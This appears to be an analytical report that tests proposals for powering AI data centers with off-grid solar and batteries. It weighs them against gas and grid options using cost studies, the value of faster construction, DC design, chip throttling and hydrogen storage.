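Texas has begun to approve similar arrangements, usually with a power plant next to the data center. Holbrook and colleagues describe one that state regulators approved in May 2026, between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center. Both deals approved by then require the data center to cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a request from the grid operator, so that the plant can send its full output to the grid. A large battery could provide that backup.

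A large solar site could also sell its surplus electricity to a nearby town. Handmer described this as reversing the usual relationship, in which the utility orders the data center to disconnect. But a 5 GW data center built to his specifications would have far more surplus than a town could use. Its panels would produce an average of 12.5 GW, leaving about 7.5 GW before battery losses, enough for 7.5 million homes by Epoch AI's comparison.

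Most of that surplus would come at midday and in the sunnier months, when other solar farms also have plenty to sell. The developer would also need permission to connect a new power source to the grid, which takes five years or more according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*, though the data center could run in the meantime.

### The forecast for 2027

Handmer told Patel that by 2027 most data centers breaking ground would be powered mainly by solar. He said nearly every well-known AI company had called him, and that they were discussing sites of about 5 GW, with more than 90% of the power from solar. But companies that call a prominent solar advocate are probably more interested in solar than most. Handmer admitted he didn't know when builders such as Meta would run short of transformers or spare grid capacity.

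By December 2026 the forecast showed little sign of coming true. In September, Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter. Nearly all the projects they describe run on gas. Microsoft had signed contracts for more than 5 GW of on-site capacity in 2026, about half of it with the oil and gas company Chevron. Google was installing 930 MW of off-grid gas turbines in Armstrong County, Texas, and planned 900 MW of fuel cells alongside more than 1 GW of gas turbines in Wyoming.

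These orders won't all become working power plants. Holbrook and colleagues expected on-site generation to power only about 3 GW of computing equipment in the United States by the end of 2026, and some failed projects were already reselling their turbines. Handmer's deadline could also stretch to the end of 2027. But a sudden switch to solar is unlikely because, as Patel pointed out, a company breaking ground in 2027 would already have been planning the site in 2025.

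The large project most similar to Handmer's plan is also Google's. *Google, Intersect launch 1GW-plus clean energy-backed data centre project in Texas* (Ojha, 2026) describes a data center under construction in Gray and Roberts Counties, with more than 1 GW of wind, solar and storage beside it. These will supply most of its electricity from the first day, and an on-site gas plant will supply the rest. This site and the one in Armstrong County are both in the Texas Panhandle, so a difference in sunshine does not explain why Google chose renewables for one and gas for the other. The project supports Handmer's case for on-site renewable power, but it includes wind and may not be mostly solar.

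Google's largest solar project does not count toward the forecast, because it supplies the regional grid. Conkling and Scott (2026), in *Our largest solar and battery storage project ever*, say that the Steel River site in Arkansas will have 2.5 GW of panels and 2.9 GWh of batteries by 2029. Under Handmer's recipe, that many panels could run a 250 MW off-grid data center, which would need 6 GWh of batteries. Steel River can operate with less than half that battery capacity because other power plants supply the grid after dark. But a data center that buys solar power through the grid still needs a grid connection.

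Over the longer term, the International Energy Agency also expects gas to remain the largest source of power for American data centers by a wide margin through 2035. It expects solar generation for these data centers to grow from about 20 million MWh in 2025 to just under 100 million in 2035, according to Fierce Network. The 2035 figure is equivalent to an average of about 11 GW. Handmer expected data centers to run almost entirely on solar by around 2040, and told Patel that mainstream forecasters had repeatedly and wrongly predicted an end to solar's growth.

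The best working example of his approach is much smaller. The data center company Crusoe worked with the battery recycler Redwood Materials and the solar company Erthos to power four modular data centers in Nevada. Fierce Network reports that Crusoe had the first one running in about four months. The system was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, and Crusoe then announced that it would expand from four modules to 24.

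Redwood said the original system was 12 MW and 63 MWh and served about 2,000 AI chips. If each chip needs about as much power as an H100, including cooling and other equipment, the load is roughly 3.5 MW. The batteries could then supply that load for about 18 hours, between the 15 hours in Handmer's Wyoming simulation and the 24 hours in his Texas recipe. With 24 modules of the same size, the load would be about 21 MW, or 2% of a 1 GW data center.

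An availability of 99.2% means about 41 hours of downtime in seven months, or 70 hours a year at the same rate. That is better than the 98% Handmer found most economical in Wyoming, but well short of the 99.99% he promised in Texas. Fierce Network calls the system off-grid. If it had any grid backup, the panels and batteries alone would have been available less than 99.2% of the time. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, considers solar and batteries a good fit for small data centers that would work alongside the gigawatt-scale ones.

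## January 2026: a direct-current design without gas, and what independent studies found

In January 2026 Handmer and Matt Weickert, who led Terraform's solar project, published "Direct Current Data Centers", a blog post describing a design without gas backup. They judge it by tokens per dollar, the chips' output divided by what the owner spends on chips and power. By that measure, as in Handmer's November 2024 simulation, an occasional power shortage is acceptable if preventing it would cost more than the lost output is worth.

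### Joining panels, batteries and chips at 1,000 volts

Solar panels and batteries supply direct current (DC), and chips run on it. The grid carries alternating current (AC), so an ordinary solar farm converts its output to AC with inverters, and the data center converts it back. Handmer and Weickert avoid both conversions by connecting panels, batteries and chips at about 1,000 volts DC. The high voltage reduces the current, which keeps the cables to a practical size. Delivering 1 MW takes 1,000 amps at 1,000 volts, but about 21,000 amps at the 48 volts used inside a server.

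Data center builders are already moving toward DC inside their buildings. Hackaday's *DC In The Data Center For A More Efficient Future* (2026) describes a plan to convert incoming power to 800 volts DC once and send it straight to the computer cabinets.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using DC throughout lowers the lifetime cost of off-grid solar power by an average of 18%, or $90 per MWh. About 90% of the panels' output reaches the chips, compared with 83% in an AC system. The higher efficiency accounts for roughly half the saving, and the rest comes from not buying inverters and other AC equipment. For a site in West Texas with 100,000 chips, the cost falls from $330 to $270 per MWh.

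Newkirk and colleagues put the limit for one 1,000-volt circuit at about 1 MW, so a 1 GW data center would need around a thousand circuits. Their main design links them with a ±10,000-volt DC line, which adds 2.4% to the cost.

Faults are also harder to stop in a DC system. Alternating current drops to zero 120 times a second, which helps a circuit breaker put out an electric arc, but direct current never does. Some of the protective equipment isn't on the market yet, and most electrical workers have trained on AC. The chips also work in step during training, so their combined load can swing by tens of megawatts within milliseconds, according to the consultancy E Source. Newkirk and colleagues think lithium iron phosphate batteries can respond fast enough, but they want tests of complete systems above 100 MW.

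### Slowing the chips before dawn

Throttling means running the chips more slowly to save power. A chip's power use is roughly proportional to its speed times the square of its voltage. A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, and if voltage falls in proportion to speed, power falls with the cube of speed. At 97% of full speed, a chip uses 0.97³, or about 91%, of its full power, so giving up 3% of the output saves about 9% of the power.

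Suppose a 1 MW data center has 6 MWh left in its battery and 12 hours until the panels can carry the load. At full speed, it runs for six hours and then stops, losing six hours of output. If it instead draws 0.5 MW for all 12 hours, the chips run at 79% of full speed and lose the equivalent of 2.5 hours at full speed.

Handmer and Weickert propose a controller that rations power in this way before dawn. They found it cuts lost output by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6. At the lower end of that range, a site that would have lost 2% of its output loses about 0.9%. This makes the design without gas much more plausible, because the last percent or two of utilization requires so many extra panels.

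The cube rule doesn't apply to everything in the building. If a fifth of the load in the example were pumps, networking and other equipment that can't slow down, the chips would have to run at 72% speed. They would lose 3.3 hours of output, and the improvement would shrink to a factor of 1.8. The controller also has to predict when the sun will be strong enough, and the battery can run out if the morning is cloudy.

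### The post's cost comparison with gas

For 1 MW of load, Handmer and Weickert compare 15 MW of panels and 15 MWh of batteries with a gas turbine and ten years of fuel:

- Solar: 15,000 kW × $200 + 15,000 kWh × $200 = $6.0 million
- Gas: $2.5 million for the turbine + 87,600 MWh × $55 = $7.3 million

Because the chips cost $50 million either way, solar lowers the total by only about 2%, from $57.3 million to $56.0 million. The post also estimates that computing in orbit would cost about twice as much as on the ground. Near-constant sunlight in orbit can save little money because the power supply is only 11% of the cost on the ground.

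The gas total treats a dollar of fuel in the tenth year as equal to a dollar today. At the post's own prices and an interest rate of 7%, the ten years of fuel cost $3.4 million in today's money, and the gas option costs $5.9 million in total, slightly less than solar. A longer comparison would help solar, since panels last about 25 years and need no fuel, although the batteries would need replacing.

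Handmer and Weickert reduce the choice to a rule. A site can do without gas when

1.3 × battery cost per kWh + solar cost per kW < $500

If each costs $200, the left side is $460. The worked example implies a similar threshold, because dividing the $7.3 million cost of gas by 15,000 kW of panels gives $487 per kW. The factor of 1.3 gives batteries somewhat more weight than the example does, as if the site had 19.5 MWh of storage.

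### The test at American prices

S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) compares gas with solar and batteries for a 627 MW data center in West Texas that would open in 2028. Power from a combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the turbine's waste heat to make more electricity, would cost $61 per MWh, compared with $130 for solar and batteries. The gas figure includes the plant as well as the fuel, so the post's $55 for fuel alone looks high for West Texas. At half that fuel price, the post's gas option would cost $4.9 million, well below its solar option.

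S&P Global prices solar at $1,118 per kW and a ten-hour battery at $2,103 per kW, or about $210 per kWh. Handmer and Weickert's rule gives about $1,390 at these prices, nearly three times the threshold, and their 1 MW system would cost about $20 million. Almost all of the difference comes from solar, since the battery price is within about 5% of theirs.

| Source of prices | Solar, per kW | Batteries, per kWh | Result under the rule | Cost of 15 MW of panels and 15 MWh |
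|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 post | $200 | $200 | $460 | $6.0 million |
| Terraform's array, with the post's battery price | $700 | $200 | $960 | $13.5 million |
| Newkirk and colleagues, DC system, 2022 dollars | $904 | $280 | $1,270 | $17.8 million |
| S&P Global, 2028 dollars | $1,118 | $210 | $1,390 | $19.9 million |

Handmer's own company, Terraform, paid $700 per kW for its solar array. At that price, the system would exceed the rule's threshold even if the batteries were free.

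The system in Handmer's post is larger than it needs to be at these prices. One design by Newkirk and colleagues, for a site in southern California, has about 7 MW of panels and 16 MWh of batteries per megawatt of load, and costs $10.7 million per megawatt at their prices. It has almost the same storage as Handmer's system, but its array is less than half the size.

S&P Global's system is even smaller, with 4.3 MW of panels and 14 MWh of batteries per megawatt of load. That meets the load on average but not through several cloudy days in a row, so $130 per MWh understates the cost of reliable off-grid solar. The gas figure is also too low for a site with no other supply, because maintenance and breakdowns would stop the gas plant for 9% of the year and the comparison includes no backup.

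Even so, the extra $69 per MWh is affordable. It would add about $490 million, or 6%, to the yearly costs of the 1 GW data center that Epoch AI modeled, which is less than it would cost to leave the finished site without power for a month.

### Why solar costs more in the United States

Part of the gap between Handmer's price and S&P Global's comes from the design. *The Path To 1 ¢/kWh Solar Costs for Terraform Industries* (ckalitin, 2026) uses a federal breakdown of solar farm costs to estimate that Terraform's kind of array avoids about half of them. It needs no inverters, transformers or grid connection, its panels sit on fixed racks instead of trackers, and no developer takes a profit. ckalitin is an enthusiast who hopes to work for Terraform, and some of the cuts are guesses. But even half of S&P Global's price is $559 per kW, almost three times what Handmer and Weickert assume. Newkirk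 and colleagues keep the trackers and find that switching to DC lowers the price of the finished array by only 15%.

The panels are also more expensive. Newkirk and colleagues price them at $402 per kW, or 40 cents per watt, while the world price in 2025 was 9 cents. The difference comes partly from older price data and partly from trade policy. The United States doubled its duty on Chinese solar cells to 50% in 2024 and added heavy duties on solar products from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam in 2025. In January 2026 it raised one of its duties on Chinese grid batteries from 7.5% to 25%.

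A 50% duty on a panel priced at 9 cents per watt adds less than 5 cents per watt, so the duties probably matter more because they push American buyers toward expensive suppliers. The 200% tariff that Handmer dismissed in August 2025 would raise the post's solar price from $200 to $380 per kW. Under the January rule, the result would then rise from $460 to $640, well past the point where he recommends dropping gas.

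S&P Global leaves out federal tax credits, which can cover 30% of the capital cost for projects that meet wage and apprenticeship rules. At that rate, the $20 million system would cost $14 million, still about twice the post's gas option. But a July 2025 law ended the credit for solar farms that start construction after July 4, 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027.

Batteries can still earn the full credit if construction starts by the end of 2033. They account for only $3.2 million of the $20 million, so the credit on them is worth less than $1 million. For projects begun in 2026 or later, the law also limits the share of Chinese components, which makes it hard to combine the credit with the cheapest equipment.

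Revenue from surplus power could offset some of the system's cost. In Texas, the post's array would produce an average of 3.75 MW, which is 2.75 MW more than the 1 MW load. ckalitin suggests using such a surplus to make fuel on the site, which needs no power line. Terraform's process requires electricity at about 1 cent per kWh to compete, and at that price the surplus would earn about $240,000 a year. Over ten years that is $2.4 million, or 40% of the cost of the post's $6 million system and 12% of the cost at S&P Global's prices.

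### The value of getting power sooner

Newkirk and colleagues, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, estimated the cost of construction time. They divided the continental United States into 4,317 areas and designed a power supply for the same data center in each one. The data center holds 100,000 H100 chips and needs up to about 131 MW. They simulated its cooling and power use hour by hour, then searched for the cheapest off-grid system that could carry the full load at least 99% of the time. They compared DC solar, AC solar, gas turbines with diesel backup, and a grid connection.

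They assumed that solar takes two years, gas takes about four and the grid takes 2.5 to 5, depending on the state. Until the power is on, they charge each option for lost computing at $2.40 per chip per hour, the market rent for an H100. With future costs and electricity both discounted at 7% a year, the adjusted cost is

(construction + operation + lost computing) ÷ electricity delivered

The rent on 100,000 chips comes to $2.1 billion a year, far more than any difference in the cost of electricity. In southeastern Colorado, gas is the cheapest of the three off-grid options before the adjustment and the most expensive after it:

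| Option in southeastern Colorado | Time to build | Levelized cost per MWh | Cost per MWh including lost computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar and batteries | 2 years | $288 | $731 |
| AC solar and batteries | 2 years | $374 | $819 |
| Gas with diesel backup | 4 years | $173 | $1,260 |

With these build times, DC solar is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If gas takes only 36 months to build, DC solar is still cheapest in about 55%, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%. Gas does best in cloudy regions such as the upper Midwest, Appalachia and the Pacific Northwest. The grid is cheapest in East Texas, where power prices are low and connections are relatively quick.

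This is the best independent support for Handmer's proposal, but it depends on solar being ready sooner than gas. If gas also took two years in southeastern Colorado, it would cost $651 per MWh after the adjustment, less than solar. The study leaves out gas piston engines, which many developers have chosen over turbines. Its two-year estimate for solar is the shortest time in the December 2024 study's range. Newkirk and colleagues checked the estimate with a solar designer, who gave a range of 16 to 24 months, but they assume no delay in acquiring land. A 5 GW site would need about 40 times as much land as theirs.

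The study's results also help show how reliable an off-grid site should be. Raising availability from 90% to 99% yields extra computing worth about $200 per MWh, which covers the added cost in every climate zone tested except Seattle's. Going beyond 99.9% isn't worth the cost in any of the zones. These results support the 98% availability favored in Handmer's November 2024 simulation over the 99.99% in his August 2025 recipe.

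The worst five days of the year largely determine the size of the system, so costs can differ widely between places with similar average sunshine. DC solar costs $210 per MWh at a dry site in western Colorado and $610 at a foggy one in northern California, though both get about the same sunlight over a year. A typical weather year tends to leave out the worst storms, and when the researchers tested 14 actual years, costs averaged about 4.5% higher at the median site.

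### What a month of delay costs

Handmer and Weickert put the cost of waiting for a turbine at $20 million a month. At the rent Newkirk and colleagues use, each megawatt of their data center earns about $1.3 million a month, so earning $20 million would take about 15 MW. At $20 million a month, the 1 MW system in the post's cost comparison would earn back the $50 million price of its chips in two and a half months.

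A flat charge for turbine delay leaves out the time it takes to build the solar site. If gas takes four years and solar takes two, only the two-year difference counts against gas. The charge also leaves out what a company can save if it knows its power will be late and buys the chips later or installs them somewhere else in the meantime.

Newkirk and colleagues allow for the first point but not fully for the second, because they count the entire rent as lost. At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 million per megawatt, an H100 and its share of the building cost about $39,000, or 90 cents an hour over five years. An owner who can postpone that spending loses only $1.50 of the $2.40 hourly rent. In the median location, an hour of chip time must be worth at least $1.61 for DC solar to beat the grid. Since $1.50 is below that threshold, this rough calculation suggests the grid would be the better choice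 in slightly more than half of the country.

The same calculation shows how much earlier than gas solar must be ready to justify its higher price. At S&P Global's prices, the post's 1 MW solar system costs $12.6 million more than its gas option. At $1.50 per chip-hour, 1 MW is worth about $840,000 a month, so solar has to be ready 15 months sooner to make up the difference. The required lead is shorter for a company that has already paid for its chips, or that values them above the market rent because it is racing a competitor.

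### Hydrogen for winter

Throttling can make a battery last through a night, but not through a month with little sun. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) proposes storing surplus solar energy from summer as hydrogen for winter. The site would make the hydrogen by splitting water, keep it in underground salt caverns, and turn it back into electricity when the panels fall short. The process loses more than half of the energy, but an oversized array produces enough surplus to cover the loss. Adding cavern storage also costs far less per kilowatt-hour than adding batteries.

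The paper estimates that adding hydrogen would save a 1 GW data center $1.1 billion a year compared with panels and batteries alone. At a constant load, that is about $126 per MWh, nearly as much as S&P Global's estimate of the entire cost of solar power. A saving that large implies a very expensive battery-only system, probably one built to run at full power through the winter. Handmer and Weickert avoid most of that expense by letting the chips slow down, so hydrogen would save them much less. It would also limit them to places with suitable salt formations and require equipment that few data center builders have used.
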